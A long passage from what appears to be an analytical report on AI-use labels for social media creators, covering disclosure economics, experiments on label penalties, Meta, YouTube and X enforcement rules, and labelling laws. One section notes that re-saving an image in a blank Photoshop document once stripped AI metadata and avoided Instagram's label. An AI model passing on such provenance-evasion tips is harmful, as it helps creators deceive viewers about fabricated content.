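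Each creator in the model posts only once. Someone who conceals AI use in ten posts, each with a 23% chance of detection, has a 93% chance of getting caught at least once if the chances are independent. This makes concealment less attractive only if the damage spreads from the detected post to the creator's other posts, and especially for someone with a loyal audience. But the chances may not be independent. A creator whose editing software strips out the metadata may escape detection every time and soon learn that concealment is safe.

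Finally, creators in the model either tell the whole truth or say nothing. LeeYouk points out that a person could admit to removing a small object from a picture while hiding that AI generated the whole image. This partial disclosure might make the picture more credible than silence would. In LeeYouk's trial of detailed disclosures, one creator selected "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images. This may well have been a mistake, but it shows that a completed disclosure form can be inaccurate.

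### Why viewers don't read silence as an admission

Creators would gain little by hiding their AI use if viewers assumed that anyone who said nothing had used AI. According to a classic argument in economics, known as unravelling, viewers would assume roughly this.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie, but can stay silent. Buyers should assume that a silent seller's box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers should assume exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and reveals the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts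 about a product.

The argument implies that creators who used no AI would announce it to stand out. Creators who used a little would then say so, to avoid being mistaken for those who used a lot. Eventually, only the heaviest users would stay silent, and everyone would take silence as a sign of heavy use.

This process can't easily start, because the creators with the most favorable fact to disclose, that they used no AI, can't prove it. Viewers can't check that a video involved no AI the way a buyer can count apples. The standard labels only show that AI was used, and denying AI use earned no extra trust in the experiments described earlier, so creators who don't use AI stay silent too.

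Milgrom's argument also requires that the audience can tell when someone is withholding information. A missing AI label may mean that the creator is hiding AI use, but it may also mean that the creator used none or that the rules exempt the video.

Some viewers enjoy AI content and others avoid it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that staying silent can be the safest choice when the sender doesn't know what the audience prefers.

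People are also less suspicious than the theory requires, even without these complications. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 people played a disclosure game for 45 rounds. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player guessed the number and earned more for accuracy, while the first earned more when the guess was high. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 revealed it, as the theory predicts. Most of those with a 2 stayed silent, and they earned more by doing so because the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers.

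Players reached the predicted outcome only when they learned the true number after every round. Viewers of a social media feed rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them which unlabelled videos were AI-generated. Evidence is mixed on whether giving people more general information helps. In a VoxEU column, Jin, Luca and Martin reported that players guessed better when told how often others had disclosed each number. In the revised version of their paper, such information didn't seem to change behaviour.

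Participants in Zhu and Molnar's email experiment also underestimated how common AI use was, particularly among people they knew. On average, they thought that 32% of the US population and 25% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues used AI at least weekly to write or edit messages. About 38% of the participants had done so on two or more days in the previous fortnight. If followers think of a favourite creator as something like a friend, they may be even less inclined to suspect the creator of using AI.

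When people do suspect AI use, it is often because of flaws in the work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* found that reviewers who suspected AI complained much more than other critical reviewers about shallow content and poor presentation. Some used "AI-generated" as an insult for generic writing, while others pointed to evidence such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Creators who conceal AI use may therefore escape suspicion if their work is good, and people who write badly without AI may be suspected of using it.

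### Which content ends up with a label

Because not disclosing is fairly low-risk, the creators who disclose will mostly be those who would lose little from a label. Suppose 1,000 creators have each made an AI video, and a label would reduce its value by 0% to 40%, with creators spread evenly across that range. The platform detects 30% of undisclosed AI content and imposes no sanction, and $v$ and $k$ are 1 and 0.8 as before. Disclosure then benefits only creators whose label penalty is below about 8%.

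| Group | Creators | Average label penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 197 | 4% |
| Conceal and get caught | 241 | 24% |
| Conceal and escape | 562 | 24% |

A researcher who studied only the creators who disclosed would find an average penalty of 4%, although the average for all 1,000 is 20%. The measured penalty would be smaller because the creators with the most to lose did not disclose.

More than half of the labelled videos in this example come from creators who tried to conceal their AI use. If the labels look the same, viewers who distrust concealers may also come to distrust the honest creators who share their label. That would raise the label penalty and persuade some of the 197 to stop disclosing. Grossman calls a similar process the "lemons problem", in which good sellers lose out because they can't distinguish themselves from bad ones. Nobody has measured whether AI labels are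 losing credibility this way.

Labeled content also skews towards posts that a label doesn't hurt, such as obvious fantasy and posts from accounts built around AI. Creators of realistic fakes, which most need labels, have the strongest reason to leave them off. Viewers who mostly see labels on obvious fantasy may come to expect all AI content to look that way, and become less alert to a realistic fake that has no label.

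### Is the label penalty a fault or a fair reaction?

Critics of the penalty can point out that viewers respond differently to identical content when AI use is disclosed. Carney and colleagues found that the loss of engagement didn't come from lower perceived quality, and readers marked down prize-winning stories that AI presumably hadn't written. If a video is just as funny as before, a notice that makes people withhold their likes seems to penalize the creator without good reason.

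A simple label can also imply far more AI use than there was. Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) feared that people would think "that I didn't do any work", and those open to disclosure generally preferred to explain how they had used AI. The extent of use also seems to matter in the book market. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, books with only light AI text made up 17.1% of titles and 16.2% of sales. A yes-or-no label would group them with books containing substantial AI text, which did much worse.

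Defenders of the penalty can reply that people care how things are made and are entitled to. Zhu and Molnar give the example of a handwritten apology, which is better evidence of remorse than a text message because it takes more effort. A chatbot's apology could have the same wording and still be worth less to the recipient. Similarly, some of the likes for a video of a storm are for the effort of standing on the quay to film it. If an AI-generated storm video gets those likes too, it is because viewers are mistaken about how it was made, and a label removes only the likes its creator hadn't earned.

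Given the finding that labels work through perceived effort, the penalty is probably part fair judgment and part error. Viewers who infer low effort are right about a creator who typed one prompt, but wrong about an animator who spent a week on a generated film. The error is likely to be largest for creators who did most of the work themselves, though the experiments described earlier disagree about whether people penalize AI assistance less than full AI authorship.

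Most large video platforms require AI labels to prevent deception, but viewers also use them to judge effort. A loss of likes is easier to defend when the video shows a fake storm that people might have believed than when the creator filmed a real storm and used AI only for the narration, which was unlikely to mislead anyone about the event.

The dispute also affects how to read the model. Wu, Zhang and Mehra find that a disclosure rule can lower the overall quality of content when AI work is better than human work, because it discourages some creators from using AI. Their measure counts every AI post at its full value $v$, as though viewers lose nothing by not knowing how it was made. Suppose an AI post has $v = 1.2$, but viewers who know about the AI value it at 70% of that, or 0.84. Replacing the post with human work worth 1 is a loss of 0.2 if their discount is a prejudice, but a gain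 of 0.16 if it reflects something they reasonably care about.

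## Which label designs cost honest creators less?

Instagram said on 2 December 2026 that an AI label would not by itself make a post less visible (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). If that is true, most of what a labelled post loses on Instagram comes from viewers' reactions. Those reactions depend partly on the label's wording, which posts get it and where it appears.

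Some of the loss to creators who disclose AI use is fair, because viewers are responding to how the content was made. The loss is needless when the label misleads viewers into thinking, for example, that AI made an entire photograph when it only removed a speck of dust. A good design informs viewers without causing needless losses.

The easiest way to reduce the loss of likes is to make the label hard to see. If a share $n$ of viewers notice the label and it makes them $\ell$ less likely to like the post, the average loss is $n\ell$. For example, if half of viewers notice the label and $\ell$ is 14%, the average loss is 7%. A smaller label that only a quarter of viewers notice cuts the loss to 3.5%. Fairer wording that halves the reaction of those who notice the original label also cuts the loss to 3.5%, but twice as many viewers notice the disclosure as with the smaller label. Researchers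 who measure only engagement can't distinguish between these two effects.

### Describing the process or warning of harm

Process labels describe how content was made ("made with AI"), while harm labels warn about its possible effects ("may mislead"). Wittenberg and colleagues tested both kinds and found that each reduced belief in misleading posts, according to LeeYouk's summary. Process labels alone had little effect on people's intention to engage with a post. Harm labels, and labels combining both messages, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

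Older research on misinformation warnings gives some idea of how a harm label affects engagement. In *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024), a generic warning reduced the intention to comment from 25% to 20%. The intention to like a post stayed at about 8%, but that rate is so low that the experiment could easily have missed a drop as small as the one on TikTok.

Honest creators should therefore prefer process labels. A "may mislead" warning would be odd on the storm video, because its creator has already said that it is AI-generated. The warning makes more sense when somebody presents a generated storm as news.

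Viewers often treat a label about how content was made as a judgment about whether it is true. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labelling the AI images made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels on 24 simulated posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. One group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and the other saw no labels. According to LeeYouk's summary, the labels reduced belief in both true and false claims with AI images. The labels also made people more willing to believe false claims with human-made images, perhaps because they took the missing label as a sign of accuracy.

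An experiment with science posts in China had a stranger result. In spring 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight AI-written posts about food safety and disease, half of them true and half false. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice stating that a detector had found it to be AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts. The rise was about 0.7 points if the main coefficient in the results, −0.922, is the interaction between the label and the type of post, as its size suggests:

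$$0.209 - 0.922 = -0.713,$$

where the minus sign means that false posts lost credibility when the notice was absent.

The researchers suggest that people see AI as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a careful explanation. More simply, the notice may have made people less sure of their own judgment, so they rated both kinds of post closer to the middle of the scale. The posts had no usernames or like counts, so readers had little else to judge by.

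The label's effect on false claims differed across these studies, but in all three it made true claims less credible. Labeling an AI image could therefore make a creator's accurate health advice less credible. The researchers in China propose adding a second notice that nobody has independently verified the information, but they didn't test it, and it could make accurate posts even less credible. Narrower wording such as "AI-generated image" might help by making clear that the label is about the picture, but this also needs testing.

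### What Meta learned about thresholds

Meta has changed its label's wording and its threshold, the amount of AI use that triggers a label, several times since 2024.

| Date | Wording | Which posts got it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "Made with AI" | Any post with AI signals in its file, or whose creator declared AI use |
| July 2024 | "AI info" | The same posts |
| September 2024 | "AI info" | Shown on AI-generated posts, but only in the menu for AI-edited ones |
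| December 2026 | "AI content" | Required on realistic AI content, with minor edits exempt |

Instagram's AI label originally depended on the editing tool rather than the resulting image. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) describes removing a speck of dust from a beach photograph in Photoshop. Using Generative Fill, an AI tool, triggered the label, but the Spot Healing Brush could produce exactly the same picture without triggering it.

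Photographers were also getting a label that the rules didn't ask them to add, because Instagram applied it automatically to images with AI signals.

Meta made the label less accusatory by renaming it in July, but didn't change which pictures got it. In a statement reproduced by The Verge Today, Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, argued that platforms should describe an image as made with AI only if it is wholly AI-generated. Meta came closer to this in September, when it moved the notice for edited pictures into the post's menu, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again*. That spared photographers most of the loss, mainly because hardly anyone would see the notice there.

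Exempting minor edits from an AI label can make the label more informative as well as fairer. Suppose 1,000 people use AI to remove dust from their photographs and 100 people post fully generated pictures. If every file gets the same label, only 9% of the labelled pictures are fully generated, so a viewer who assumes that a labelled picture is fully generated will usually be wrong. If the platform exempts minor edits but still labels 5% of them by mistake, 50 retouched photographs and 100 generated pictures carry the label, and the viewer's assumption is right two-thirds of the time.

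Instagram's December 2026 rule requires creators to label an image if people could reasonably mistake it for a real photograph, but exempts beauty filters, background blur and colour correction, according to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*. However, metadata may not show how much AI changed the picture. In September 2026, gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* reported that the "AI Content" label was appearing on photographs after people used Canva's background remover, while some fully generated images had no label.

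Creators can also exploit an exemption for small edits, because a small edit can change what a picture means. Adding a crack to a photo of a lighthouse alters few pixels but could convince people that a storm had damaged the building. A sensible threshold would depend on what viewers might wrongly believe, and judging that is harder to automate than counting pixels or reading metadata.

Instagram and its video app Edits now warn creators before they post if a file contains AI signals, and show which tool added them when that information is available. This is a simple way to help creators who didn't realize that an editing app had used AI. It also helps people who want to conceal AI use, because they learn that the metadata is still there and can remove it before trying again. This took little skill in 2024, when PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not*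 found that pasting an edited picture into a blank Photoshop document and saving it was enough to avoid the label.

### Does a more detailed label help?

*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three levels of label detail with 105 people, nearly all undergraduates. The basic label read "AI-generated". A longer version also described the image and named the AI model, and the longest added that the picture might not accurately represent real events. Three of the AI images were low-stakes, such as mountains, and three were high-stakes, such as protests.

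People rated the longest label 0.7 points clearer than the basic one on a five-point scale, and 1.1 points more informative. The amount of detail did not significantly affect whether they would like, share or comment on an image, or how much effort they thought it had taken to make. The image's subject mattered more, since people rated their willingness to like low-stakes images about 0.4 points higher.

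Chen and colleagues found that a longer label on an AI image wasn't noticeably worse for engagement than a short one. This is weaker than their conclusion that platforms can add detail without reducing engagement. With about 210 ratings for each level of detail, the test would probably have missed a difference of less than 0.2 points, which could matter to a creator. The experiment also didn't measure the effect of labelling itself, because every AI image had a label.

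Among news readers, by contrast, trust and subscriptions fell only when the disclosure was detailed. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people political and lifestyle articles with no disclosure, one line about AI use or a detailed account. Both kinds of disclosure made readers check sources more often, especially the detailed one. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version.

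The one-line disclosure led readers to check sources without significantly reducing their trust in the article. But with only 40 participants, the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust. Most of those who preferred the one-line disclosure also wanted the option to open a fuller explanation.

A label with a visible line and more explanation behind a tap is a reasonable design, provided the visible line contains the important facts. According to Meta's figures, people hardly ever tap on labels, so almost nobody sees the explanation. If a travel creator used AI only to remove passers-by, the label "AI removed people from the background" protects her much better on the post than in a menu.

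Vague wording may be worse than either a short or a long label. In *The Paradox of AI Content Labeling*, Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 760 people and found that ambiguous labels made them avoid content more than clear labels or no label did. They attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas. Someone who can't tell whether a picture is real may find it easier to scroll past than to work it out.

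This raises doubts about softening a label to protect creators. When Meta moved the notice for edited photographs into the menu, it told viewers that a picture "may have been" modified with AI, which leaves open whether AI was involved and how much. If viewers react as they did in those experiments, this wording could reduce a creator's views more than a plain statement of what AI did. Platforms hedge because they can't be sure what their detectors have found, but a creator who discloses AI use knows what happened, so the label can state it plainly.

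### Crediting what the person and the AI did

Disclosures that explain the creator's own work have some of the most promising results. Specific explanations were associated with higher pledges on Kickstarter, and naming a demanding AI tool removed the loss of engagement in the TikTok study's experiments. The reason for using AI may matter too. LeeYouk cites research by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the stated reason was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money. The images still reduced trust in the organization compared with photographs.

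LeeYouk built a test feed called Unspectacular Feed around this kind of explanation. Creators list the AI techniques they used. They can also add their purpose, source images and prompts, and mark the altered parts of a picture. Viewers can open this record or blur the AI-made areas. In November 2026, LeeYouk reported a trial in which 15 creators each uploaded three images about a conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 viewers judged nine prepared posts.

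A good explanation didn't always make viewers trust the image. In 26 of 135 evaluations, the viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image. An AI picture of a world leader, for example, scored 3.5 out of 5 for disclosure and 1.7 for trust. This is arguably the right response, since an honest account of a fabricated scene shouldn't make anyone believe it. Creators may still benefit, because 11 of the 15 viewers agreed that a profile summarizing past disclosures helped them judge a creator's reputation.

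The trial didn't compare these records with an ordinary label or measure likes, so it can't show whether crediting reduces the label penalty. The creators also had trouble filling in the records accurately. All 15 received the same fully generated picture of an airstrike, with a description of how it was made. Nine classified it as a simulated scene, but two chose "visual enhancement" and two chose "scene extension", which both suggest that the picture started as a real photograph. Only six marked nearly the whole picture as AI-made. Nine creators attached a source image to another picture that came with no original.

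These creators had no reason to cheat, but someone who did could attach an unrelated photograph as the "original" or describe hours of editing that never happened, and the platform would struggle to disprove it. Detailed records also take time, and the median creator needed 17 minutes for three posts. Seven of the 15 worried that others would reuse their prompts. Short optional explanations seem more practical for everyday posts, with full records for work where the creator expects a dispute.

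### Grades of AI involvement

A platform could instead offer a few fixed grades, such as "AI-enhanced" and "AI-generated". The experiments described earlier disagree about whether this helps.

Even if grades work at first, they give creators of fully generated posts a reason to choose the milder one. In the Copenhagen experiments, an emotional post lost 24 points of emotional engagement with the "AI-enhanced" label and 46 with "AI-generated". Suppose 100 enhanced posts have the correct label, but 50 of 100 generated posts also claim to be enhanced. If viewers learn this and react to the average post with the label, the loss for "AI-enhanced" becomes

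$$\frac{100 \times 24 + 50 \times 46}{150} \approx 31.$$

The honest creators now lose 31 points instead of 24 because of other people's false labels.

Detectors are poorly suited to distinguishing AI-enhanced images from fully generated ones. The one LeeYouk used caught 73% of fully generated images but only 35% of partly edited ones, and it couldn't show which parts AI had changed. It might expose a generated picture labeled as human-made, but not one labeled as "enhanced". Requiring the original photograph for the "enhanced" label would make cheating harder, though a creator could generate a fake original too.

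### Where and when viewers see the label

Late disclosure reduced the loss for AI-enhanced emotional posts in Copenhagen, but not for fully generated ones. If a platform put every label at the end of the video, many viewers would scroll away before seeing it, and others would already have pressed like. The creator's numbers would improve partly because fewer people knew about the AI. An end label is easier to justify for retouched footage of a real storm than for a generated storm, which people might share before the label appears.

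Hiding labels in menus and descriptions has the same drawback. YouTube instead made its label more prominent in May 2026, which could reduce creators' likes further because more viewers notice it. A platform that wants a more prominent label to be fair to creators should also make the wording more precise.

An account-level label lets viewers know that a persona is AI-generated before they become attached to it. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* suggests that Instagram's tag could help make AI-based creators a legitimate category. This kind of label suits an account that posts only AI-generated cats, but it would cast doubt on everything posted by the travel creator, who mostly films real places. She could avoid this by opening a separate account for AI work, but someone else could do the same to keep an embarrassing label away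 from their main audience.

### Marking camera footage and human work

Platforms could also label what is real. Instagram has introduced a "camera capture" label for posts it can confirm came from a camera, according to KBY Technologies. So far the label covers only photographs and videos taken with Instagram's own camera. Instagram says the label doesn't affect reach and that a post without it isn't necessarily AI-made.

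This lets people who don't use AI say so with some credibility, which they couldn't do before. If most real footage had the label, its absence would start to look suspicious, and creators would gain less by concealing AI use. But many creators film with other cameras and edit elsewhere, so for now a missing label is very weak evidence of AI use. If viewers treat it as a warning, they will hurt photographers with better equipment. This would be the reverse of the implied authenticity effect that Pawelczyk and colleagues found, in which AI labels on some images made unlabelled ones seem slightly more real.

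Nobody appears to have tested the label's effect on viewers. A person could get the label on an AI video by pointing the Instagram camera at a screen playing it. Genuine footage can also deceive if the caption gives the wrong place or date.

A "human-made" label covers more kinds of work, including writing and illustration, but is harder to verify. Participants in LeeYouk's early interviews worried that the category was ambiguous and that people would use it strategically. For instance, it isn't obvious whether a painting is human-made if the artist asked a chatbot for ideas. Statements that no AI was involved did not increase trust in the experiments described earlier, so an unverified label would probably help honest creators little.

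### Telling only the platform

Creators would lose the least under private disclosure, in which they declare AI use to the platform but viewers aren't told. There seem to be no published tests of this design. Meta's 2024 menu notice is the closest real example, but viewers who opened the menu could still see it.

A platform could use a private record of creators' AI declarations to check complaints about posts, apply viewers' AI filters or train a better detector. Creators might also report minor AI use more candidly if the public couldn't hold it against them. But they would have to trust the platform not to reduce their reach because of the declaration, and they would find it hard to tell if it did.

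Private disclosure also fails to inform viewers. A creator could declare a fake disaster video to the platform, let millions of people believe it, and later point to the declaration as proof of honesty. Private disclosure is unsuitable for realistic fabrications, and it wouldn't satisfy the EU's requirement to label deepfakes. It makes more sense for colour correction or the removal of a speck of dust, where viewers lose little by not knowing. Meta's December rule exempts such minor edits, so creators need neither a label nor a declaration.

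## Which enforcement rules make honesty pay?

Even a well-designed label usually puts an honest creator at some disadvantage, so creators who stay silent come out ahead unless silence can hurt them too. In April 2026, Meta warned on its help page only that there "may be penalties" for leaving off a required label. Meta has since set a definite penalty for undisclosed AI use, and YouTube and X have also introduced new rules. A creator's incentives under each rule depend on the chance of getting caught, the size of the penalty and whether late disclosure cancels it.

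### Meta's three steps in 2026

Instagram's "AI creator" tag, introduced in spring 2026, was optional. Instagram said that using it wouldn't affect how it recommended an account's posts, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*. The ranking system therefore neither penalized nor rewarded honest creators for using the tag, and an AI persona that passed for a human could ignore it.

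At the end of August, Instagram replaced the tag with "AI-generated profile" and made it compulsory for accounts that feature an AI-generated person. A spokesperson said accounts that didn't use it "may soon see limits to their reach", according to Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*. MediaPost reported that Instagram would treat these accounts' posts as "non-recommendable", which also makes it harder for them to earn money. Creators who use AI tools but appear as themselves don't need the label.

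Instagram said it made the change because people dislike finding out later that a seemingly human profile features an AI-generated person. Newspapers had also recently exposed such accounts. The New York Times found hundreds of AI "wellness" influencers, some claiming to be doctors. Much of these accounts' appeal depends on passing as human, so they were never likely to use an optional label.

The third step, on 2 December, applied the same penalty to individual posts. If Meta detects a realistic AI image, video or audio recording without the required label, it stops recommending the post, which disappears from Instagram's Explore page, Reels suggestions and Feed recommendations but stays visible to followers. The rule covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to KBY Technologies.

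Meta notifies the creator, and the post becomes eligible again if the creator adds the label or successfully asks for a review. Instagram says it handles most reviews quickly, and the technology site Thurrott put this at a few days. *Instagram Cracks Down on Unlabeled AI Content* (Faisal, 2026) reports that accounts that repeatedly leave labels off can lose recommendations for the whole profile, including posts that needed no label. Hutchinson writes that the limits on Facebook can cover an entire profile or Page.

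KBY Technologies concludes that Meta "has made labelling cost nothing". This could be true only of Meta's own ranking rules, because viewers may still react to the label.

The penalty also applies only to posts that Meta detects, as EconoTimes notes. Meta says on its policy page that detection depends on C2PA and IPTC metadata, and that it is "not possible" to label everything. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, since it has failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse, which are far worse than a missing label. Meta hasn't said how many accounts it expects to restrict. The rule was three days old on 5 December, and there are no data yet on whether it has increased labelling.

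### What YouTube and X do instead

Under YouTube's May 2026 rules, creators can correct most automatic labels themselves. According to YouTube's announcement, a label based on C2PA metadata is permanent only if the metadata shows that the content is fully AI-generated.

This correction process is fairly lenient toward people who made only small edits, since metadata showing that they removed a speck of dust wouldn't make the label permanent. But dishonest creators can use it too. If YouTube's detector flags an AI-generated storm video that has no metadata, its creator can declare that the detector was wrong, and the label should disappear unless a reviewer steps in.

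An automatic label does a creator no more harm than an honest disclosure, so only YouTube's penalties for people who "consistently" choose not to disclose can act as a deterrent. According to its help page, YouTube may remove their content or suspend them from the Partner Programme. Suspension is a serious threat to a channel that depends on advertising revenue, but it can't deter one that hasn't qualified for the programme.

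X has a narrower rule, which covers AI-generated videos of armed conflict. In March 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that people who posted such videos without disclosing the use of AI would be suspended from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days, and permanently after a further violation. X relies on metadata and on Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. The notes let X catch videos whose metadata is gone, but only after people have seen them.

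| Rule | Who is likely to get caught | What they lose | Does late disclosure restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, single post | Creators whose files still contain AI signals | Recommendations for the post | Yes |
| Meta, repeated violations | Accounts with several detected posts | Recommendations for the whole profile | Apparently |
| Instagram, AI personas | Profiles that feature an AI-generated person | Recommendations for the profile | Yes |
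| YouTube, automatic label | Creators of photorealistic AI videos that YouTube detects | Nothing beyond the label | There is nothing to restore |
| YouTube, consistent non-disclosure | Channels that YouTube's staff review | Videos or Partner Programme income | YouTube doesn't promise this |
| X, war videos | Paid creators whose videos have AI metadata or a Community Note | 90 days of payments, then all of them | No, the suspension has a fixed length |

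X's fixed suspension can deter people even if X rarely catches them. A creator who earns $1,000 a month from X might make an extra $200 by not disclosing that a war video is AI-generated. A 90-day suspension would cost that creator about $3,000, so concealment stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds about 7%. A creator who earns $20 a month would lose only $60, so a first violation that brings in $200 pays even if detection is certain. An account that spreads propaganda and takes no money from X would lose no income.

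### Why it can pay to wait for a notice

If creators can fully cancel a penalty by disclosing late, they have a reason to wait until the platform catches them. The travel creator's AI storm video would get 14,000 views with no label and 11,000 with one. If she posts it on Instagram without a label, and adds one as soon as Meta notifies her halfway through the video's run, she keeps the 7,000 views she already has and gets another 5,500, half of the 11,000. Her total is 12,500 views, 1,500 more than if she had labeled the video from the start.

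The same reasoning works in general if four quantities describe the video:

- $f$ is the share of views that a labelled post keeps, as before.
- $d$ is the chance that the platform detects the undisclosed AI use.
- $s$ is the share of views that the post gets before the notice arrives.
- $r$ is the share of the remaining views that the interruption costs, even though the creator adds the label.

With the views of an unlabelled, undetected post set at 1, disclosure brings in $f$ and concealment brings in

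$$(1-d) + d\,[\,s + (1-s)(1-r)f\,].$$

The two are equal when

$$d^* = \frac{1-f}{(1-s)\,[\,1-(1-r)f\,]}.$$

If the notice arrives immediately ($s=0$), this reduces to the earlier break-even formula without a sanction, with $1-r$ in place of $k$. For a label penalty of 7%, the table shows the detection rate above which disclosure is the better choice. "Never" means concealment is still the better choice even if the platform catches everyone.

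| Views before the notice | Interruption costs nothing | Costs 20% of remaining views | Costs 50% of remaining views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27% | 13% |
| 50% | Never | 55% | 26% |
| 80% | Never | Never | 65% |

In the first column, late disclosure cancels the penalty completely. Better detection can't solve the problem in that case, because a creator who gets caught ends up with at least as many views as an honest one.

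In practice the interruption probably hurts the creator somewhat. A post that spends a day outside recommendations may lose momentum, and a clip about the day's news may be worthless by then. The loss depends on how quickly the creator responds, and someone who adds the label within minutes of the notice may lose hardly anything.

The timing of detection matters as much as the rate. Platforms can read metadata at upload, so the first row applies to files that trigger Instagram's warning before posting, and creators gain little by waiting to disclose. The other rows apply to AI content that a platform recognizes only later, perhaps after complaints. Waiting therefore most benefits creators whose files contain no readable metadata, who are also the hardest to catch.

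Meta could keep part of the penalty after a creator adds the label, for example by waiting a week to restore recommendations. For the storm video, getting caught would be worse than disclosing only if the creator lost more than 1,500 of the remaining 5,500 views. The loss would have to be much larger to deter her from concealing in the first place, because many concealers are never caught. At a detection rate of 45%, she would have to lose nearly all the remaining views.

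Full restoration still has advantages, because it gets a label onto the post quickly and is fair to creators who misread the rule. If adding a label late restored nothing, a creator who received a notice would have little reason to do so, and followers would keep seeing the video unlabeled.

### Limits for repeat offenders

Account-wide limits let a platform forgive a first mistake and still punish people who repeatedly wait for a notice. To see how large the limits have to be, suppose that the travel creator regularly posts AI videos like the one of the storm, that notices always arrive halfway through a video's run, and that the platform stops recommending anything from her profile after the third detection. Suppose also that 6,600 of a labelled video's 11,000 views come from recommendations.

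| | Detection rate of 23% | Detection rate of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from concealing AI use in one video | 2,655 views | 2,325 views |
| Average number of videos until the third detection | 13 | 6.7 |
| Total gain by then | About 34,600 views | 15,500 views |
| Videos the limit must cover to cancel the gain | 6 | 3 |

These are the estimated detection rate for undeclared deepfakes and an upper bound on the rate for undeclared AI content in general. Even at the lower rate, excluding six videos from recommendations would be enough to make disclosure worthwhile. Someone who posts daily publishes that many in less than a week, so an account-wide limit can work without being severe, provided it lasts long enough.

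It is unclear whether Meta's account-wide limit lasts. EconoTimes mentions "multiple infractions" without giving a number, and Faisal reports that adding the label lifts the restriction. If a creator can restore a whole profile by labelling a few old posts, the limit has the same weakness as the penalty for a single post.

A creator could also conceal AI use until she was one notice short of the limit, then start disclosing and keep everything she had gained. The limit would keep her honest from then on, but only if her record doesn't expire. Meta could make this strategy riskier by keeping the number of permitted violations secret, but honest creators who make mistakes would then be equally unsure how close they were to the limit.

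These measures do little against disposable accounts. An operator with 50 automated accounts can abandon one when Meta restricts it and continue with the other 49. The limits work best on creators who have built a following under one name, and those creators already had the most to lose from exposure.

### When the platform is wrong

Enforcement also affects people who didn't use AI or used it only for minor edits. In September 2026, when Instagram was applying its label to photographs edited with Canva's background remover, gen-ai.news suggested that Meta's system might be detecting low-level metadata or traces of editing rather than AI-generated content. At that time, a mistake resulted in a misleading label, but since 2 December it can also result in lost recommendations.

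A photographer who receives such a notice can ask for a review or falsely declare AI use. The false declaration may reduce views less. If a photograph would get 10,000 views, 3,000 of them from recommendations during the days a review takes, the photographer would lose 3,000 views by waiting and 700 by accepting a false label with a 7% penalty. Some honest people will therefore label real photographs as AI, which hurts them and makes the label less informative for everyone else. Meta could avoid this by leaving a disputed post in recommendations until someone has reviewed it, but then dishonest creators would dispute every notice.

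False accusations become more serious when they count towards an account-wide limit. If Meta wrongly flagged 1% of human-made photographs, a photographer who posted 300 in a year would have about a 58% chance of at least three false flags. The 1% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster, because someone who always uses the same background remover will keep triggering the same mistake. A fair system would erase a violation after a successful appeal and count several flags with the same cause as one offence.

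The risk also depends on which AI tool a creator uses. IPTC notes that in March 2026 LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the test images and videos from OpenAI's models, but detection of Meta AI's images was uneven. Two creators who break the same rule can therefore face very different chances of a penalty.

Small creators have more to lose under Meta's rule, because they depend more on recommendations. They are also less likely to have staff who follow changes to the rules and handle appeals. The warning before posting should help them most, because it lets them fix an honest mistake before it reduces their reach.

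### What the law requires

Several governments now require AI labels as well, but they put the duty on different people.

| Place | In force since | Whom the rule binds | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2026 | AI providers and people who use AI professionally | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China | September 2025 | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | Penalties under existing internet laws |
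| India | February 2026 | Platforms and AI services, and users through them | Loss of legal immunity for users' posts |
| New York | June 2026 | People who produce or create advertisements | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
| California | August 2026 | Large AI providers, with large platforms to follow in 2027 | $5,000 per violation, per day |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial by the time viewers first see it. The duty applies only to "deployers", which excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. It therefore covers a creator who earns a living from fake storm videos but not a hobbyist who posts one for fun.

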